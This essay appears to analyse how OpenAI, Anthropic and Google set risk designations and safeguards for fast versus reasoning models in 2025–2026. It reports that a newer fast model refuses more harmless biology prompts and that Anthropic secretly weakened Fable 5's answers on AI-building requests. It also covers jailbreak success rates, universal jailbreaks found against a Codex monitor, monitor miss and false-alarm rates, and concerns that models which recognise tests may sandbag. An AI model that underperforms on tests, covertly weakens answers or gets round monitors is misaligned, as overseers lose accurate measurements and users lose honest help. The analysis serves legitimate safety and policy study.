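The explanation rests on three tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into deliberately vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden string. In CVE-Bench, it has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. The third test, the cyber range, asks it to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, step by step. GPT-5.5 Instant scored between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking on the first two. On the cyber range, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries, these were the results:

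| Model | Scenarios passed, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 12 |

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High because the model closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI already treated as High. OpenAI added that the fast model was significantly less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking because it did poorly on long tasks.

OpenAI ran these tests at "xhigh" reasoning effort to find out the most the model could do, but deployed the model at low effort. ChatGPT users who selected Instant therefore got a weaker version of the model than OpenAI had tested. If the designation is supposed to describe the product, it appears not to match what those users got.

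The designation makes more sense if it describes the model rather than the effort setting OpenAI deploys. Someone who stole the weights could run GPT-5.5 Instant at any effort, and OpenAI could raise the deployed setting later without further training. A patient user might also recover some of the missing reasoning by asking follow-up questions. OpenAI had taken the same approach with gpt-5-thinking, applying its safeguards even when developers set the model to minimal effort. The drawback is that users of a low-effort model get interruptions that its ordinary answers might not justify. OpenAI doesn't discuss how GPT-5.5 Instant performed on the cybersecurity tests at low effort, so we can't tell whether the deployed version would have met the threshold for the designation by itself.

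For AI self-improvement, OpenAI ran no tests, on the grounds that GPT-5.5 Instant was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. (Elsewhere in the card it attributes the same conclusion to "evaluations of final checkpoints", which is hard to square with not having run any. The phrase resembles one in the GPT-5.1 addendum and may be a leftover.)

The argument works for self-improvement because GPT-5.5 Thinking was itself below High in that category. It wouldn't have shown that gpt-5-main was below High in biology in August 2025, because OpenAI was already treating the stronger model, gpt-5-thinking, as High.

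### Biology, where OpenAI gave no reason

GPT-5.5 Instant's biology results don't explain its designation. OpenAI ran four of the tests it had used for GPT-5:

- On virology troubleshooting, the model beat the median expert's 22.1%, as did every model in the comparison.
- On ProtocolQA, it fell below the experts' 54%, as did every other model.
- On tacit laboratory knowledge, it came out just above the experts' 80% if refusals and evasive answers count as correct, and below 80% if they don't.
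- On TroubleshootingBench, it scored below the comparison models and below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile expert score.

Of these figures, OpenAI called only 36.4% an "indicative threshold" in the May card. The others were baselines for comparison. The first fast model to be treated as High therefore fell short on the only biology test with a stated threshold.

OpenAI said only that it was treating "this launch" as High and activating the associated safeguards. Unlike in August 2025, it didn't mention precaution, readiness or a lack of definitive evidence. For cybersecurity, it argued that the fast model matched a thinking model already designated High. That argument would have been weaker in biology, given the TroubleshootingBench result.

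OpenAI may have relied on evidence outside the four tests, or it may have been preparing to put more capable models in the same place in ChatGPT, as it did three months later. It may also have seen little reason to leave biology out once it had decided that Instant needed monitors and account enforcement for cybersecurity. Judging by OpenAI's earlier decisions, I lean toward some mixture of precaution and convenience, but nothing in the card favors one explanation over the others.

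### What the safeguards added

Because OpenAI had designated GPT-5.5 Instant as High, it gave the model the same kinds of protection that gpt-5-thinking had received nine months earlier. OpenAI tested the biology safeguards in two steps.

OpenAI first tested the model alone, on some of the hardest prompts it could put together, to see how often training by itself prevented a forbidden answer. The model did worse than before on the synthetic prompts, which OpenAI had written or generated rather than taken from real conversations. OpenAI then repeated the tests with the monitors switched on and reported that the model and monitors together performed significantly better.

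So the monitors were making up for a weakness in the training. OpenAI never documented such monitors for gpt-5-main, and the May result suggests that they matter at least as much for a fast model as for a thinking one, because a fast model has little other protection when its training fails. GPT-5.5 Instant also did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant against simulated attackers who adapt over a long conversation, although OpenAI was still revising that test and called the results directional. On cybersecurity requests, however, the model's training held up at least as well as that of the comparison models.

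### GPT-5.6 turns speed into a setting

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped dividing its main models into Instant and Thinking. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which was cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and cybersecurity, with safeguards tailored to each. Sol and Terra, for example, run with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI doesn't list Luna among the models with that protection. OpenAI also began to report test results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, so that readers could see how much scores fall when a model answers quickly.

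OpenAI changed ChatGPT's everyday models on August 6, 2026, almost exactly a year after releasing GPT-5. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the update, describes new versions of Sol and Luna that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna became the default for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription, according to *GPT-5.6免费了？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. These users could press a "Think" button to make Luna reason for longer. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, with a slider for effort. OpenAI said a billion people used ChatGPT each week.

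In August 2025, OpenAI promised to merge its fast and thinking models into one, and Sol with a reasoning slider comes close. Users can now get more reasoning from the same model, without a router sending their message to another. A separate designation for the fast option would make little sense, because that option is Sol or Luna at a low setting.

The August card also states a testing rule more clearly than earlier cards did. OpenAI measures capability at maximum effort, to get an upper bound, and safety at the lowest effort it deploys, because that is how most people use the models. Both choices are cautious, because low effort could hide some of a model's capability and high effort could make it look safer than it is for most users, as reasoning helps models refuse.

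Both models passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI concluded from this that both should stay High. The virology threshold was now 31%, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert, whereas the May card had used the median expert's 22.1%. The ProtocolQA threshold stayed at 54%, but OpenAI now described it as the experts' 80th percentile instead of their consensus.

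OpenAI also counted test results to decide whether a model had reached the Critical threshold. Sol fell short on two of the three Critical tests, and OpenAI skipped the third because its result couldn't have changed the outcome under the company's "currently applicable majority rule".

That rule doesn't appear in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which calls for a judgment based on all the evidence taken together. OpenAI was reportedly rewriting the framework in August 2026, but the biology thresholds hadn't visibly changed by September, when its system cards still defined High in the same terms. OpenAI had instead changed how it used test scores to decide whether a model was High.

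### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI released Astra, the flagship GPT-6 model, on September 3 and treated it as High in biology as a precaution (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra passed three of the four tests, two of which OpenAI was considering retiring because models had become too good at them. OpenAI added that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change its conclusion.

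On September 22 it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card and designated both High in biology and cybersecurity. The biology results of the three most recent fast models show how the line developed:

| Test | Threshold in September 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-6 Luna (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Above 22.1% | Above 31% | 49.1% |
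| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below 54% | Below 54% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Just above 80%, counting refusals as correct | 82.97%, counting refusals as correct | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below 36.4% | Above 36.4% | 38.6% |

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol each passed two of four tests, short of a majority. Sol missed the tacit-knowledge threshold by less than a point. OpenAI still designated both models High, noting that it had done the same for their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

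The count of passed tests may be too low, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the September scores for Sol and Luna count refusals as correct. Counting them that way raised Astra's tacit knowledge score from 63% to 90%. If Luna's scores don't include this adjustment, and it refused even half as often as Astra, it would probably have passed a third test with it. But if the scores are already adjusted, OpenAI kept the designation without the majority it had cited in August.

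GPT-6 Luna was also easier to jailbreak than the larger GPT-6 models. OpenAI collected prompts that attacker models had designed to get past earlier GPT models, and tested how often each new model refused the high-risk biology ones with no help from monitors. Astra refused 97.3%, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%, but the comparison is biased against it because the prompts were designed to defeat models of its generation. The fast model had become much more robust but, as in 2025, still let through far more attacks than the flagship.

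The stronger training made Luna refuse harmless biology prompts more often, with the rate rising from 1.1% in GPT-5.6 to 4.2% in GPT-6.

On October 7, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updated versions of the two models. The next day, Moon's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-6 was rolling out to every plan. If OpenAI kept the arrangement from August, free users now get GPT-6 Luna by default and subscribers get GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI had designated the September versions of both models as High, and it presumably carried the designation over to the October update, as it had with the August update of GPT-5.6.

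In November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for new versions of Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as designating both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI was therefore still willing to give models in the same release different designations. Unlike in August 2025, it named each model and stated its result, so readers don't have to infer Sol's status from a list of safeguards.

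GPT-6.2 brought little change in biology. Mowshowitz noted that scores on the High-level tests had slipped slightly, and worried that models which recognize a test might deliberately underperform on it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) likewise found no distinct step change. It also found that an early version, tested with the biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer safeguards had again made up for a failure in training.

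### Better models or a different test?

Fast models did become more capable. GPT-6 Luna scored 49.1% on virology, while SecureBio measured 41.4% for gpt-5-thinking in August 2025 on what appears to be the same set of questions. The two scores come from different testers and possibly different settings, but the gap is fairly large. In about a year, OpenAI's fastest model seems to have overtaken, on this test, the thinking model that OpenAI had designated High as a precaution.

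It's harder to find such a gain before May 2026, when the designation changed. Health scores are a poor substitute for biology scores, but OpenAI published them for four Instant models in a row. On the difficult version of HealthBench, adjusted for answer length, the four models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant scored 21.6, 23.3, 20.2 and 22.9. GPT-5.6 Luna then reached 28.7 in August. If those scores reflect the settings users got, the everyday fast model hardly improved on this test in the six months before OpenAI designated it High, then gained 5.8 points in the next three.

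The testing rule better explains the May designation, at least in cybersecurity. Version 2 of the framework already required OpenAI to test models at their most capable settings. This made little difference for gpt-5-main, which didn't produce a long chain of thought. Once Instant could reason, it had a much more capable setting to test, so a fast model could be designated High without a change in policy.

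This account fits the biology results less well. OpenAI stated the effort level for GPT-5.5 Instant's cybersecurity tests but not for its biology tests. If it also ran the biology tests at xhigh, the model fell short on TroubleshootingBench even at its strongest setting, and OpenAI must have based the designation on something else. If it ran them at low effort, the scores understate the model's ability, and part of the apparent improvement from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna comes from the change in effort level.

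The larger gap in the record covers the months before May 2026. From November 12, 2025 to May 5, 2026, ChatGPT's fast models could reason about a question, but according to OpenAI's later account, none of them counted as High. OpenAI may have been running biology monitors on them anyway, as it had on o3. It published no biology scores for GPT-5.1 Instant that would show whether the monitors were needed.

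## How other developers and laws draw the line, and routing as a safeguard

Anthropic made a similar distinction between its models before OpenAI did. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with its strictest safeguards and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without them.

### Anthropic's split in 2025

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, the baseline, it trains models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protects the model weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds real-time classifiers that can block prompts and answers, a bug bounty for jailbreaks, and security against sophisticated non-state attackers.

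Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Opus 4 was the company's first deployment under ASL-3. Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

Anthropic's reasons for applying ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 resemble those OpenAI gave three months later. Anthropic hadn't determined whether the model needed the protections, but applied them anyway so that it could develop and test them before it had to rely on them. It said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

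The line moved as the models improved:

| Claude model | Released in 2025 | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | February | ASL-2 |
| Opus 4 | May | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| Sonnet 4 | May | ASL-2 |
| Opus 4.1 | August | ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September | ASL-3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October | ASL-2 |

The mid-sized Sonnet line went from ASL-2 to ASL-3 in four months. OpenAI's fast line took nine months to make the equivalent move.

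Anthropic drew its line by how dangerous a model was, not by whether it thinks before answering. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes as a "hybrid reasoning" model, can either answer at once or reason first. It got the lighter standard because Anthropic's tests had found only limited risks that it would help produce weapons, according to the launch announcement, which CMSWire reproduced.

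OpenAI never published a sentence like that about gpt-5-main, partly because the two companies' policies differ. Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher standard if a model had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. So Anthropic couldn't leave a model under ASL-2 just because nobody had shown it to be dangerous. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with no finding either way has no designation.

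Anthropic once tried to quantify how far below is "sufficiently far", using a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling. It dropped the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one, so outsiders couldn't work out Anthropic's margin, just as they couldn't work out OpenAI's.

Anthropic's product was also easier to reason about because people chose a Claude model by name from a menu. Someone using Sonnet 4 had picked the model with lighter protection and stayed on it. Anyone could make that choice, so the gap in access was the same as in ChatGPT, but nobody moved between standards of protection mid-conversation without knowing.

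### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which I treat as current, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model it offers to the public. It can analyze similar models together but must justify the grouping.

ASLs now describe only the protections Anthropic already has in place.

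Anthropic gives a model released between reports its own risk analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analyzed. Smaller models will rarely meet that condition, but Anthropic has published findings about them anyway. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 was less capable than its larger models and would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though it acknowledged some uncertainty about this.

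The policy's threshold for known weapons is significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, which is close to OpenAI's High threshold. But the safety argument Anthropic recommends at that threshold is about products. A developer should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "their usage of product surfaces" or by stealing a model's weights. For ChatGPT in August 2025, such an argument would have had to cover gpt-5-main, because users had access to it.

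This is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but doesn't guarantee. Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy from the research organization GovAI, concludes that being honest about such limits is better than making commitments a company won't keep.

### A separate assessment for Gemini's thinking mode

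Google DeepMind's safety framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous skills, with an alert threshold below each one to warn that a model is getting close. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it hadn't reached any critical level.

On August 1, 2025, six days before OpenAI released GPT-5, Google released Deep Think, a mode built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that explores several lines of thought in parallel. Google gave the mode its own model card, which reported that Deep Think's knowledge of some weapons scenarios was enough to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

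Google therefore treated extra thinking as a reason for a new assessment. OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking-pro, its own parallel setting, but gave it the same designation as gpt-5-thinking. Neither approach shows whether a weaker model such as gpt-5-main needs safeguards.

### What the law counts as a model

Company frameworks like these have served as a foundation for regulation, GovAI notes, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three attach their main duties for advanced AI to models rather than products, but they count models differently:

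| Rules | What counts as a covered model | When a fast model could fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | It comes from a separate, smaller training run |
| California's SB 53 | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Its total is below 10^26 |
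| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | It meets neither test |

A router that only chooses between models wouldn't count as a covered model under any of these definitions. Coverage depends on how the developer made the models behind it.

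Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and includes everything the developer later builds on that run. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking share a pre-training run. If they do, the EU would regard them as one model rather than two, and OpenAI's risk assessment would have to cover both.

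The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. It has a rule for the second case. A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For example, it can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise calls for. Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause severe harm.
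- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk.

gpt-5-main might have met the second condition with gpt-5-thinking as the reference, but OpenAI would have needed biology scores for the fast model to show it. The third condition would have been harder. Jailbreaks worked on gpt-5-main more often, and OpenAI documented no biology monitor for it.

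The Code also lets a developer write a single report on several models if readers couldn't understand the safety measures for one without the others. A routed family fits that condition well. But the report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public might still not have seen gpt-5-main's scores.

California's law took effect in January 2026, so it did not apply to GPT-5's launch. It requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's framework.

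When a developer fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model, SB 53 counts the computation that went into the original toward the new model's total. A fast model built on a very large base would therefore count as a frontier model, though a small model trained from scratch on a larger model's outputs might not. New York's legislature had addressed that second case with the RAISE Act's distillation clause, but later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

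Neither state tells a developer where to set its threshold for biological risk. If gpt-5-main had counted as a frontier model under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to publish an assessment of it, but could still have decided that the model didn't need the safeguards for High capability.

### Routing for safety

ChatGPT's ordinary router looked for the model that would give the best answer. A developer can use the same machinery to find the safest one, and since September 2025 there have been at least three examples:

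| System | Requests that move | Receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from September 2025 | Messages that suggest acute distress | At first, a reasoning model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Some high-risk cybersecurity requests | A less capable model |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Many requests about biology, chemistry and hacking, and a few other kinds | A Claude Opus model |

The first example sends people to a reasoning model, and the other two send them to a weaker one, because the dangers differ. A person in distress needs a careful answer, and OpenAI said its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. A capable model is more useful to someone planning a cyberattack, so a weaker one is safer.

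### Which requests to move

All three systems depend on a classifier to recognize the relevant requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives figures for one such classifier. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It has the same two-stage monitoring for cybersecurity that gpt-5-thinking had for biology.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning monitor caught 88.8% of the answers it was meant to flag. But only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were in the harmful or high-risk categories, so about three in four flags were false alarms. Both rates would be different on ordinary traffic.

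Refusing every falsely flagged request would seriously disrupt legitimate programmers' work. Sending those requests to a weaker model is less disruptive because the programmers still get an answer. But OpenAI warns that false alarms also add to the backlog of cases awaiting review, which can delay the discovery of real attackers.

Missed requests are the more dangerous error, because the strong model then answers them. Testers spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the Codex monitor should have blocked and found 132 confirmed misses. In a separate 1,375-hour effort, they found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on its other safeguards and on its ability to detect and ban attackers.

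Anthropic dealt with the same problem by making its classifier very broad. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many were harmless. The alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology-related switches from Fable 5 to Opus by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly stay with Fable 5, while those about virology and molecular design still go to Opus.

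### Where to send them

Routing a request to another model is a safeguard only if that model handles the request more safely, and that can change quickly. In October 2025, a month after OpenAI began sending distressed users to reasoning models, it updated its fast model and reported that the new version handled these conversations just as well. It then started sending these users to the fast model, which answers sooner.

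OpenAI found that its next update, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on difficult test conversations about mental health, though still better than the August version. In early measurements on real users, it seemed to do better than the October model, but statistical confidence was low because bad answers were so rare and the trials so small. OpenAI said continued measurement after launch would help it decide whether to route such conversations to "specific safer models".

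Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic treats that model as able to help with known biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

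In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Each team finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model. The sample was tiny, but Anthropic considered the exercise the strongest single sign that the model was approaching the higher threshold.

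Anthropic treats Opus 5, which now receives Fable 5's biology requests, as having the same capability with known weapons as Fable 5. Opus 5 also has safeguards that can block a request a second time. Routing therefore removes the extra danger of the stronger model, and the receiving model's safeguards address the remaining danger. Anthropic chooses the receiving model by subject, and hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

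It is unclear whether GPT-5 should have routed biology questions to gpt-5-thinking or gpt-5-main. gpt-5-thinking was better protected but probably also better at biology. Sending it every biology question would have put them all behind the documented safeguards, but would also have given more people the stronger model's help. Sending the dangerous questions to gpt-5-main would have made sense only if OpenAI had shown that it was weak enough at biology, or had given it a monitor too.

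### What to tell the user

Anthropic's apps notify the user when the model switches and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it can trigger another switch, because Anthropic checks everything the model reads, not just the latest message. That would cover the student who got troubleshooting advice from gpt-5-thinking and then asked for a checklist. OpenAI's description of its safeguards doesn't make clear whether they would cover that case.

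If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. In the API, a flagged request fails and returns a reason unless the developer has set up a fallback.

Anthropic initially made an exception for requests about building advanced AI models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and one critic called it "secret sabotage". The company apologized and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus.

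Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced, describes a real trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it takes time to make one robust enough. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to hide the safeguard and that users should be able to see which ones apply to them. It has since made probing more expensive in some categories, including biology, by charging for requests that its classifiers block before the model answers.

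OpenAI gave users less information. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, which helps only people who already suspect a switch. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI says it may invite people with a lot of high-risk activity to verify their identity and regain full access, but it doesn't name the weaker model or mention telling users when their requests are sent to it. A security professional whose request was wrongly flagged could have mistaken the weaker model's answer for the best GPT-5.3-Codex could do.
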